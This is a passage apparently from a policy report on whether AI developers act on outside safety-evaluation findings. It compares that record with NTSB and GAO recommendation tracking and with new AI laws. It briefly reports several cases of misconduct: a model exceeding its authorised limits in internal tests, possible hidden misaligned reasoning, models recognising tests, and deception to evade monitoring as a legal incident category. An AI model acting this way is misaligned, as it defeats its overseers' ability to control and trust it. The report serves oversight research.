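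Anthropic's revision is close to a verified fix, but it only changed a document. A better argument can help the company and its readers notice a danger without making the model less dangerous. METR's other recommendations, such as tracking incidents, running extra tests and filtering training data, were more likely to affect the risk itself. METR's review couldn't include whether Anthropic later adopted them.

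METR still disagreed with parts of the final report. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down where Anthropic's tests would detect it. METR considered this unlikely and agreed overall that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

A later review shows that new evidence can resolve an evaluator's objection without any response from the developer. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was very little catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of evidence that appeared after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research.

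METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but Anthropic had reached it before much of the evidence that persuaded METR was available. A tracking system that recorded only METR's final verdict would miss this problem. A company that regularly reaches conclusions this early will eventually be wrong, so METR also recommended better evidence for future reports, including larger and more detailed surveys of how Anthropic's staff use its models. To check whether Anthropic acted on this, someone would need to compare its next surveys with the recommendations.

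### When a developer acts on its own tests

Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This may have been the most costly response to a safety finding in 2026.

Giving up a planned release is a much bigger step than patching a filter, and it shows that a leading developer will sometimes accept a large commercial cost because of a safety finding. The Belfer Center's count covers only third-party evaluations, so it wouldn't include a case like this. Developers also have reasons to respond more readily to their own tests. They get the results earlier, know exactly how their staff ran the tests, and don't have to wonder whether an outsider misunderstood the model.

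OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that developers usually act on internal findings, because outsiders learn about such findings mainly when a company acts on them or somebody leaks them. No company publishes how many adverse findings its own staff have made. Shelving the release kept the model from the public but didn't fix it, and wouldn't by itself have protected anyone if the model had exceeded its authority while OpenAI's own staff were using it. If OpenAI later releases a corrected version, an outside evaluator could rerun the tests that the original failed.

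## How other oversight bodies track follow-up

OpenAI's and METR's totals for 22 recommendations didn't match. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has issued more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 and lists the status of each in a public database. It had 416 employees in September 2025, according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*, so tracking on this scale doesn't require an enormous agency.

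### From a recommendation to its closure

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* includes a case that illustrates most of the steps in a working follow-up system. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane pitched nose-down and hit the water near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people on board. Investigators found that a nut in a tail mechanism had unscrewed in flight because a lock ring was missing.

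1. The overseer numbers each recommendation. Three of those that followed the crash became A-23-6, A-23-7 and A-23-8.
2. It names an owner, which should be whoever is best able to fix the problem. Here that was the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada.
3. It sets a deadline for a reply. US law gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer the NTSB, though manufacturers have no such duty.
4. The owner replies in writing that it will follow the recommendation, do something else or refuse.
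5. The overseer decides the status of the recommendation, so the owner can't declare its own work finished.
6. The owner supplies evidence of completion. De Havilland Canada revised its maintenance manual, which now tells mechanics to replace the lock ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism.
7. The overseer publishes the outcome, along with a list of everything still open.

The NTSB closed the three recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash. It says closure usually takes several years.

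An oversight body can close a recommendation without confirming that the danger has gone. A-23-7 concerned unapproved moisture seals, which could make the mechanism harder to assemble correctly. De Havilland Canada sent all operators a message about the seals and told them to get in touch if they found any. The NTSB accepted this as adequate, but only inspecting the aircraft would show how many still have an unapproved seal. An AI institute that closed a finding because the developer had announced a patch would likewise not know whether the danger remained.

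### How the GAO calculates its implementation rate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress and made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025. It calculates the share of a single year's recommendations that agencies have implemented after a fixed number of years. This gives agencies time to act and prevents a surge in new recommendations from lowering the rate.

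The GAO used to allow agencies four years to implement its recommendations, but switched to five in fiscal year 2025. Its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* explains that agencies often implement recommendations in the fifth year, and that the problems the recommendations address have become more complex and often involve several agencies.

| Fiscal year of the figure | Recommendations made in | Years allowed | Share implemented |
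|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 | 77% |

The last two rows describe the same recommendations, one year apart. The rate rose because agencies had an extra year to act, so the first and last columns alone give a misleading impression of recovery from a bad year. The extra year usually adds about 4 percentage points, and this time it added 7, which is encouraging. But to tell whether the fall in 2024 was temporary, readers would need the four-year rate for recommendations made in 2021. The GAO was open about allowing the extra year, and it still missed its 80% target.

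GAO staff must verify and document that an agency has acted on a recommendation, for example by interviewing officials, searching agency databases or consulting the agency's inspector general. A senior executive and a quality-assurance office then review every recommendation that staff want to count as implemented. Partly implemented recommendations don't count. Staff update the status of each recommendation at least once a year, and a public database lists the open ones.

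It would be a mistake to compare the GAO's 77% with the Belfer Center's 14% for AI findings, because the GAO allows five years and doesn't require an agency to say publicly that it acted because of the GAO. (The GAO does require evidence of cause and effect when it claims a benefit from its work, such as money saved.)

A follow-up rate measured over a fixed period leaves out recommendations that are carried out later. In 2016 the GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve people with federal student loans, and the Department of Education set them in October 2024. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) describes a 2008 recommendation on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, that Congress acted on in July 2025. Neither success would count in a five-year rate, so an overseer should keep old recommendations on its list after calculating the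 rate.

The GAO also writes to the heads of departments and agencies about its highest-priority recommendations, and sent 31 such letters in fiscal year 2025. NASA Watch's *Government Accountability Office* quotes the 2026 letter to NASA's administrator, which gives NASA's implementation rate (72%, against 77% across the government) and the number of recommendations still open (46). Four of those were priorities, and NASA had implemented no priority recommendations since the previous letter, about a year earlier. Writing to a named official doesn't seem to guarantee action, though it makes it hard for that official to claim not to know what is outstanding.

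### What "closed" means at the NTSB

The NTSB has five statuses for open recommendations and eleven for closed ones. An open recommendation may be waiting for a reply or for the board's judgement on one, or the board may already have judged the reply acceptable or unacceptable. The closed statuses, which the NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines, fall into these groups:

| Status | When the NTSB uses it | Has the recipient dealt with the problem? |
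|---|---|---|
| Exceeds recommended action, acceptable action or acceptable alternate action | The recipient has finished work that meets or surpasses the aim | Yes, in the NTSB's judgement |
| Unacceptable action | The recipient disagrees and further argument would be pointless, or it has taken too long | No |
| Unacceptable action, no response received | The recipient never replied | Unknown |
| Reconsidered | The recipient persuades the board that the action wouldn't work or might cause other problems, already complied, or was the wrong recipient | Sometimes |
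| No longer applicable | Events have overtaken the recommendation, for example because the company has closed | Sometimes |
| Superseded (four versions) | A newer recommendation includes the necessary parts of the old one | Depends on the version |

These distinctions make a big difference to the totals. By September 2025 the NTSB had issued 15,682 recommendations and had closed 82% of them with an acceptable status. Another 1,143 (7%) were open, and the NTSB had closed the remaining 11% or so, roughly 1,700, without recording acceptable action. An agency that wanted to look good could truthfully report that it had closed 93% of its recommendations by counting those closed for any reason.

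A different weakness of the 82% figure is that one year's results can barely change it, because it covers more than half a century. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* reported a success rate of almost 82% when the NTSB had issued about 12,100 recommendations. The NTSB has issued some 3,500 more since then, and the rate has hardly changed. If the next 131 recommendations, as many as the NTSB issued in 2025, all failed, the lifetime rate would fall only to about 81.3%.

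Annual figures are more sensitive, but they can also be misread. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 67 acceptable closures and 9 unacceptable ones. Dividing 67 by the 131 recommendations issued that year would be wrong, because most of the closures presumably concern recommendations from earlier years. The units also differ, since a recommendation sent to five airlines counts once when the NTSB issues it but can count five times as the airlines complete it.

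The record also varies by recipient. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* used the database to examine recommendations made since 2000 to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying. The NTSB had marked nearly 25% as closed with unacceptable action or as superseded by a new recommendation after a later crash. That figure combines two different outcomes, since the regulator may well have followed the newer recommendation. But a breakdown by recipient is much more useful than a lifetime average for deciding whether to trust that recipient.

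### How the UN and the World Bank handle it

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the number of evaluations, their quality and the response to them as parts of one system. Its Independent Evaluation Office reports each year on how many evaluations UNDP's country offices commissioned, and rates the quality of the evaluation reports. Managers have to respond to the recommendations, and UNDP posts their responses in a public database with the planned actions, the unit responsible and the due dates. Readers can therefore see if the number of evaluations is rising while their quality falls, which they can't tell from any figures AISI or CAISI publish. However, UNDP's own offices report their progress on the actions, so an action listed as completed is closer to a developer saying it has fixed a problem than to a verified fix.

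The World Bank found that tracking actions can become a formality. Its Independent Evaluation Group keeps a Management Action Record of what managers do about its recommendations. Managers used to write an action plan and then report whether they had carried it out. They could complete every item without solving the problem that prompted the recommendation, and plans went out of date as circumstances changed. Around 2020 the bank reformed the record. Managers now report, with evidence, on progress towards the outcome the recommendation was meant to achieve, and the evaluators give their own view of that progress.

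The reform seems right in principle, but progress towards an outcome is much more open to dispute than whether a manager has published a guideline. AI programmes may be able to avoid this problem for some findings, because rerunning an attack on a patched safeguard measures something close to the outcome.

### Four measures of uptake

An AI programme could describe its follow-up with four figures.

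The implementation rate covers findings from the same period, as the GAO's does:

implementation rate after k months = findings from the period that the developer fully addressed within k months / all findings from the period that are at least k months old

Time to closure should include the cases that are still open. Suppose a programme has reported ten findings. Developers closed four of them, after 1, 2, 4 and 6 months. Of the six that remain open, the programme reported two 3 months ago and four 12 months ago. The average time to closure among the closed findings is 3.25 months, which sounds quick only because it ignores every slow case. The standard remedy, which medical researchers use for survival times, is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still open after time t:

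S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every closure time up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of findings closed at that time, and nᵢ is the number that were still open and under observation just before it. The two recent findings count for the first 3 months and then drop out. The estimate is

S(12) = (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/6) × (1 − 1/5) = 0.53

If recent findings close at about the same rate as older ones, about 53% of findings would still be open after a year, so the median time to closure would be more than 12 months.

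The other two measures show whether the fixes worked and lasted:

share of closures verified = closures that an independent retest confirmed / all closures

recurrence rate = verified fixes that failed a later retest / verified fixes that somebody retested later

The recurrence rate leaves out fixes that nobody tested again. Otherwise a programme could lower it by not looking.

### Twenty findings, four different rates

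Suppose a programme reports 20 findings to developers, 12 of them minor and 8 serious. A year later, developers have closed all 12 minor findings and 2 of the serious ones. The overall closure rate is 14/20, or 70%, even though three-quarters of the serious findings are still open.

Counting each serious finding as five minor ones gives

(12 + 5 × 2) / (12 + 5 × 8) = 22/52 = 42%

This is a better summary, but the rate depends on how much weight serious findings get. If a serious finding counts as two minor ones, the rate is 57%, and if it counts as ten, the rate is 35%. No weight is obviously correct, and whoever picks it can change the rate a lot. It would be simpler to publish separate rates for minor findings (100%) and serious ones (25%).

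Now suppose outsiders retested 8 of the 14 closures and confirmed all 8, while the only evidence for the other 6 is the developers' word. The share of closures verified is 8/14, or 57%. When the developers' next models come out, the outsiders test for those eight flaws again and find that two have returned, a recurrence rate of 25%. The programme could still truthfully report a 70% closure rate in its annual review, although only 6 of the original 20 findings (30%) have a fix that outsiders confirmed and that carried over to the next model.

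### How to game a closure rate

A high closure rate can make the developer look responsible and the overseer look influential, so neither has much reason to object if the rate is inflated.

The easiest way to raise a closure rate is to recommend things that the recipient was going to do anyway. If the programme above added 20 trivial recommendations and developers accepted them all, its closure rate would rise from 70% to 85%, with the same six serious problems still open. The GAO's guidance asks for recommendations that are feasible, cost-effective and aimed at the cause of the problem. The last condition matters because an overseer that asked only for feasible things would stop raising the hardest problems. OpenAI's 14-day limit on recommendations for gpt-oss had this weakness.

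Reporting a separate rate for serious findings removes most of the benefit of adding trivial ones, but it creates a reason to argue about how severe a finding is. If the programme reclassified three of its six unresolved serious findings as minor, the weighted rate would rise from 42% to 55% and the rate for serious findings from 25% to 40%. An overseer can prevent this by setting the severity when it issues the finding and publishing any later change with the reason.

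Counting partial fixes can also inflate the follow-up rate. The GAO tracks 2,148 recommendations about wasteful overlap and other ways for the government to save money. The GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that by March 2026 Congress and agencies had addressed about 77% of these "fully or partially", but only 72% fully. The gap could be much wider for AI safeguards, because blocking the exact prompt that testers sent is a partial fix that takes very little work. Partial fixes should be counted separately, since giving them no credit would discourage useful interim steps.

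Lenient statuses are harder to spot from outside. Any closed category that doesn't require action, such as "no longer applicable", can be used to close embarrassing cases. The NTSB guards against this by publishing unacceptable outcomes. An appendix to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists the recommendations to the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard that it closed that year as unacceptable, and those for which it considers the current response unacceptable. When the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations linked to its list of most wanted improvements, it said that one had ended in unacceptable action.

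An overseer could still be too generous when it judges a response acceptable, and publishing categories won't reveal that. An outside panel could check by retesting a random sample of closed findings each year, much as the PCAOB inspects completed audits. The panel should also be able to reopen those findings. The overseer should keep its definitions stable, and if it has to change one, it should publish figures under both the old and new definitions for a few years.

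These safeguards shouldn't force recipients to accept every recommendation. The NTSB's "reconsidered" status lets a recipient successfully contest a recommendation, and an AI developer needs the same option when an evaluator has misunderstood its system. Without it, the developer might make a pointless change just to clear its record.

### What would work for AI

The Belfer Center compared third-party AI evaluators with overseers of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It concluded that developers might respond to findings more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up like those in the other sectors.

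Many oversight bodies in other fields have powers that AI evaluators lack. The US Food and Drug Administration usually gives a company 15 working days to answer a warning letter, and it can seize products or go to court if the company doesn't correct the problem. Copying its deadlines without its powers may achieve much less. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) are closer models for AI institutes, since neither can order anyone to follow its recommendations. Their records suggest that high rates of action are possible when an overseer relies on persuasion and persistent public tracking. They don't show that the tracking causes the action, because federal agencies also answer to Congress, which controls their budgets and reads the GAO's reports.

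An institute could easily adopt the basic register. The Belfer Center's 211 trackable adverse findings are less than a fifth of the number of recommendations the NTSB currently has open. Giving each finding a number, an owner, a severity, a reply date and a status would take very little extra staff time, but retesting would take much more.

A five-year implementation rate makes no sense for a model that its developer will replace within months, so an AI programme would need shorter timescales and might report rates after 30, 90 and 180 days. Brundage and colleagues recommend fresh reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and programmes should recheck fixes at the same points. If a developer retires a model with an open finding, the finding should pass to the successor until a test shows that the flaw has gone. Otherwise developers could clear their records just by releasing new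 models. Developers can already give assessors more than one version to test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors both early versions of GPT-5 Thinking and the final launch candidates.

An oversight body can publish follow-up figures without revealing secret findings. The GAO includes classified and sensitive reports in its published total, and it claimed about $4 billion in savings for 2025 from its assessment of a military programme that it doesn't name. An AI institute could list "finding 27, serious, reported in March, retest failed in May, still open" without describing the attack. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. This would let somebody outside the institute check that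 the public summary is fair. Confidentiality agreements are a bigger problem than secrecy, because an evaluator that needs the developer's approval to publish can't promise to list every open finding.

Some AI findings have no known fix. An aircraft manufacturer can add a lock ring to a manual, but nobody knows how to make a model immune to all jailbreaks or how to stop it recognising tests. If a register allowed only "open" and "closed", such findings would stay open indefinitely, and a developer working hard on them would look the same as one doing nothing. A separate status for these findings would help, provided the developer has to state what it is doing in the meantime, such as restricting who can use the model, and the institute reviews the status at fixed intervals. Developers would be tempted to claim this status for problems that are just expensive to fix, so the institute should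 decide which findings get it.

The biggest difference is that most AI evaluators can't even compel a reply. The pipeline regulator PHMSA notes in *NTSB Recommendations* that the law requires it to respond to the NTSB. A duty to reply doesn't ensure action, however. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, and a year later the NTSB issued 50 recommendations. Six months after that, the NTSB credited Congress with significant steps but complained that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the serious safety gaps. The NTSB could make this criticism publicly without risking its access to future crash sites.

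An AI evaluator can secure some follow-up by contract if it agrees a reply date with the developer before testing and keeps the right to publish "no response received" if the developer misses that date. A small nonprofit may be reluctant to use that right if it needs the developer's permission to test the developer's next model. A government institute is in a stronger position, although one that relies on voluntary agreements could also lose access.

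## What laws and agreements require after an evaluation

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that mostly require developers to publish plans and summaries. None of these laws requires a developer to respond to an outside evaluator's finding. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce serious risks and letting the European Commission order them to act.

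Many of these duties haven't started yet. As of December 2026, the main dates are:

- Already in force: the EU's rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026) and California's SB 53 (since January 2026)
- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's SB 315
- 1 January 2028: Illinois's safety frameworks and annual audits, and California's deadline under SB 813 for setting criteria for "independent verification organizations"
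- 1 January 2029: California's register of AI auditors under AB 1405

Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Six questions for each law

| Law | Must an evaluation occur? | Is there a quality standard? | Who sees the findings? | Must the developer respond? | Who verifies the response? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Yes | "State of the art" methods | The EU's AI Office, on request | It must mitigate systemic risks | The Commission can test the model, but need not | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
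| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Yes, including rigour and elicitation | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Yes, if the risk is unacceptable | The developer reassesses; the AI Office can check | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California SB 53 | Only as the developer's framework promises | No | The public and state officials, in summary | Only as the framework promises | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
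| New York RAISE Act | As in California | No | As in California | As in California | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly compliance audit | For the audit, not for evaluations | As in California; audit reports are public with redactions | No duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations | Nobody by name, though the next audit might | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
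| California SB 813 | No | The state will set criteria for verification organisations | The law doesn't require publication | No | Nobody | An organisation can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | No | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The audited company | No | Nobody | An auditor can lose its registration |

### Europe's duty to mitigate

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. An outsider's finding can trigger the duty to mitigate if it reveals a systemic risk, but the Act doesn't entitle the outsider to a reply or set a deadline for one.

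The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers are much stronger than those of any AI institute or American state agency. But the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how readily it will use its powers.

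The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can show that it complies. Under its safety chapter, a developer decides in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept. If an assessment shows that the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards, or restrict or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again. This comes closest to requiring both a response and a retest, but the developer does the retest itself and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

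Under the chapter, developers should also have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip this step if its model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers send the AI Office a report on each model, generally including any reports by outside evaluators. The office could therefore compare an evaluator's finding with the developer's response, although the public might see only a summary.

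Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A developer that hasn't signed still has to meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so.

### What the American states make developers publish

The main duties in the three state laws apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of these developers must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. It may lawfully report that they were not involved at all, unless it promised otherwise in its framework.

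The laws set no minimum standard for the framework's quality. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a developer could lawfully write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. The developer could also drop a commitment just by publishing a new framework.

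ARI preferred New York's bill, which then required reasonable safety protocols. Legislators later amended the bill to bring it closer to California's law. The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York could still add detail, because the act gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

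California and New York both considered compulsory audits and dropped them. A draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the young auditing industry time to grow. New York's final act omits the audit requirement that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

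One defence of SB 53 is that legislators didn't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. This seems a sensible way to start, but the law doesn't require developers to report what they did about each adverse finding, which is one of the most useful kinds of evidence.

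### When a finding doesn't count as an incident

All three laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. This requirement mostly doesn't cover serious evaluation findings.

Suppose an outside evaluator discovers in February 2028 that a jailbreak gets a model to give expert help with a biological weapon, and nobody has yet used the jailbreak to cause harm. The discovery wouldn't count as an incident under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act lists four kinds of incident, three of which involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but the act excludes deception in an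 evaluation designed to bring it out.

Other parts of the act might still apply:

- If the developer's framework promises to fix such flaws before release, ignoring the finding would break the law. The developer could change the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.
- If the developer claims to have fixed the flaw and knows that it hasn't, it breaks the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A reasonable statement made in good faith is exempt.
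- If the developer's assessment of risks from its own internal use of the model covers the flaw, a summary goes to the state, normally every three months.

The developer therefore has good legal reasons not to lie about fixing a problem, but may have no legal duty to fix it or to tell the evaluator that it won't.

The size of the fine also matters. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, but at most $3 million, or 0.03% of its revenue, for a single repeat violation in Illinois. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit might well cost the developer more than the fine.

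### What Illinois's auditors will check

An Illinois act is the first state law in America to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency.

The audit checks the developer's compliance rather than evaluating a model. The auditor must describe and explain any material departure from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. If the framework commits the developer only to weak tests and the developer runs them, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance. Any recommendations also concern compliance, so the act doesn't require the auditor to recommend a stronger safeguard against, say, biological misuse.

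The developer has no explicit duty to adopt the recommendations or reply to them, but it has an incentive to correct a departure from its framework, because the departure may be a violation and the Attorney General receives the report. The next year's auditor would also have to report the problem if it remained. The audits could therefore work as a yearly retest of the company's procedures, though a slow one for models that last only a few months.

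To protect independence, the act sensibly bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there, and the act doesn't provide for random assignment, a central fund or repeat checks. An auditor may therefore still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

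Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, a developer must publish a summary and a copy, but it may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep that version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court might be able to obtain it later.

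A developer may also stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents. This protects secrets but would make it much harder for anyone to inspect the auditor's work afterwards, as the PCAOB does in accounting.

Illinois could still produce a useful record. Its emergency management agency will receive every redacted audit report, and from 2029 it must send the state legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents and other information it considers relevant to frontier-model safety. The yearly report could include the number of departures auditors found and how many remained a year later, but the act doesn't require the agency to include these figures or to publish the report.

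### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws signed in September 2026 regulate the people who check AI systems but don't require anyone to hire them. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote one of the laws, SB 813, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments in a press release. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit.

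SB 813 requires a state agency to decide what qualifies an auditor as a verification organisation and when an auditor should lose that status. Each organisation will report yearly on its methods, governance and funding sources. The law doesn't require it to report how many problems it found or how many its clients fixed, though this requirement would be easy to add.

Developers have a fairly weak incentive to use these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider that an audit took place, but the audit isn't decisive. Under the original bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier.

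From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's controls for compliance with state law to register. Their reports must describe the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in access, and, where appropriate, suggest measures that would reasonably address each deficiency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

The report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to adopt the recommended measures, publish them or explain a refusal. But the auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for ten years, so much of the necessary record would already exist if a later law required developers to respond.

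### Agreements that promise access

Voluntary arrangements can develop faster than laws, and several began or expanded in 2026. None is publicly known to give anyone outside the company the power to make it respond to findings.

| Arrangement | What it promises | Duty to answer findings |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Testing before and after release, research and information-sharing | None announced; product improvements are voluntary |
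| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | None that is legally enforceable |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Outside evaluators embedded in the company | None announced; the pledges concern access and verification |
| Proposed industry standards body | Testing before deployment | Not settled |

CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the government's AI plan and new instructions from the US commerce secretary. NIST says evaluators from across the government can take part in tests and regularly give feedback through a task force that CAISI runs. NIST's announcement only summarises the agreements, so they may contain an unpublished timetable for developers to reply to feedback. If so, publishing it would not reveal any model's flaws.

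Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The board committee may be the accord's most useful part, because directors who receive an auditor's findings can order staff to act on them and would find it harder to claim later that they hadn't known. But the public would still depend on each company to disclose what its directors decided.

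Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his pledge earlier that month, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted outside teams to have "employee-like access" so that they could check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments. An embedded evaluator is well placed to see whether staff act on a finding, but evidence that they haven't is useful to the public only if the evaluator can publish it. OpenAI's contracts have given it considerable control over what assessors publish.

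The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require embedded evaluators, and OpenAI supports the bill. A discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license organisations to audit large developers, according to DLA Piper. If Congress passed a law with equivalent audit requirements, Illinois could let developers comply with that law instead of its own.

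Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the industry standards body in a July essay, and by September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing it. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, and most brokerage firms have to belong to it. An AI body that tested models but couldn't require a fix would be private like FINRA but would lack the powers that make firms comply.

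Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants a wider set of rules that includes measurement standards, ways to report failed safety checks to the right outside parties, and a duty to fix deficiencies.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City requires audits of a different kind of AI, software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer can't use such software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

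The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them. For a tool that selects candidates, this is

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for possible discrimination in American employment cases. The audit law requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not require it to change the tool or stop using it, although other discrimination laws may apply.

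The law's early results looked poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from only 13 (3.3%).

The other 95% may have acted lawfully. Some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have used it in a way the law doesn't cover, because the city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides human judgement. An employer that treats a score as one consideration among several can decide that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons. The "null compliance" in the study's title means that a missing audit could be either a violation or a lawful exemption.

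The compliance rate depends on the share of employers that the law covers. Suppose all 18 published audits came from covered employers and the students missed none:

| Share of the 391 employers covered | Employers covered | Share of those that published an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 | 92% |
| 10% | about 39 | 46% |
| 25% | about 98 | 18% |
| 50% | about 196 | 9% |
| 100% | 391 | 4.6% |

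The same 18 audits could mean that almost every covered employer complied or that hardly any did.

Published audits could also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all those in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law doesn't cover it. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion might explain the pattern.

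Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were only potential violations, and one company could have had several, so the figures don't show that half of the companies broke the law. But the difference is strong evidence that the department's checks missed problems.

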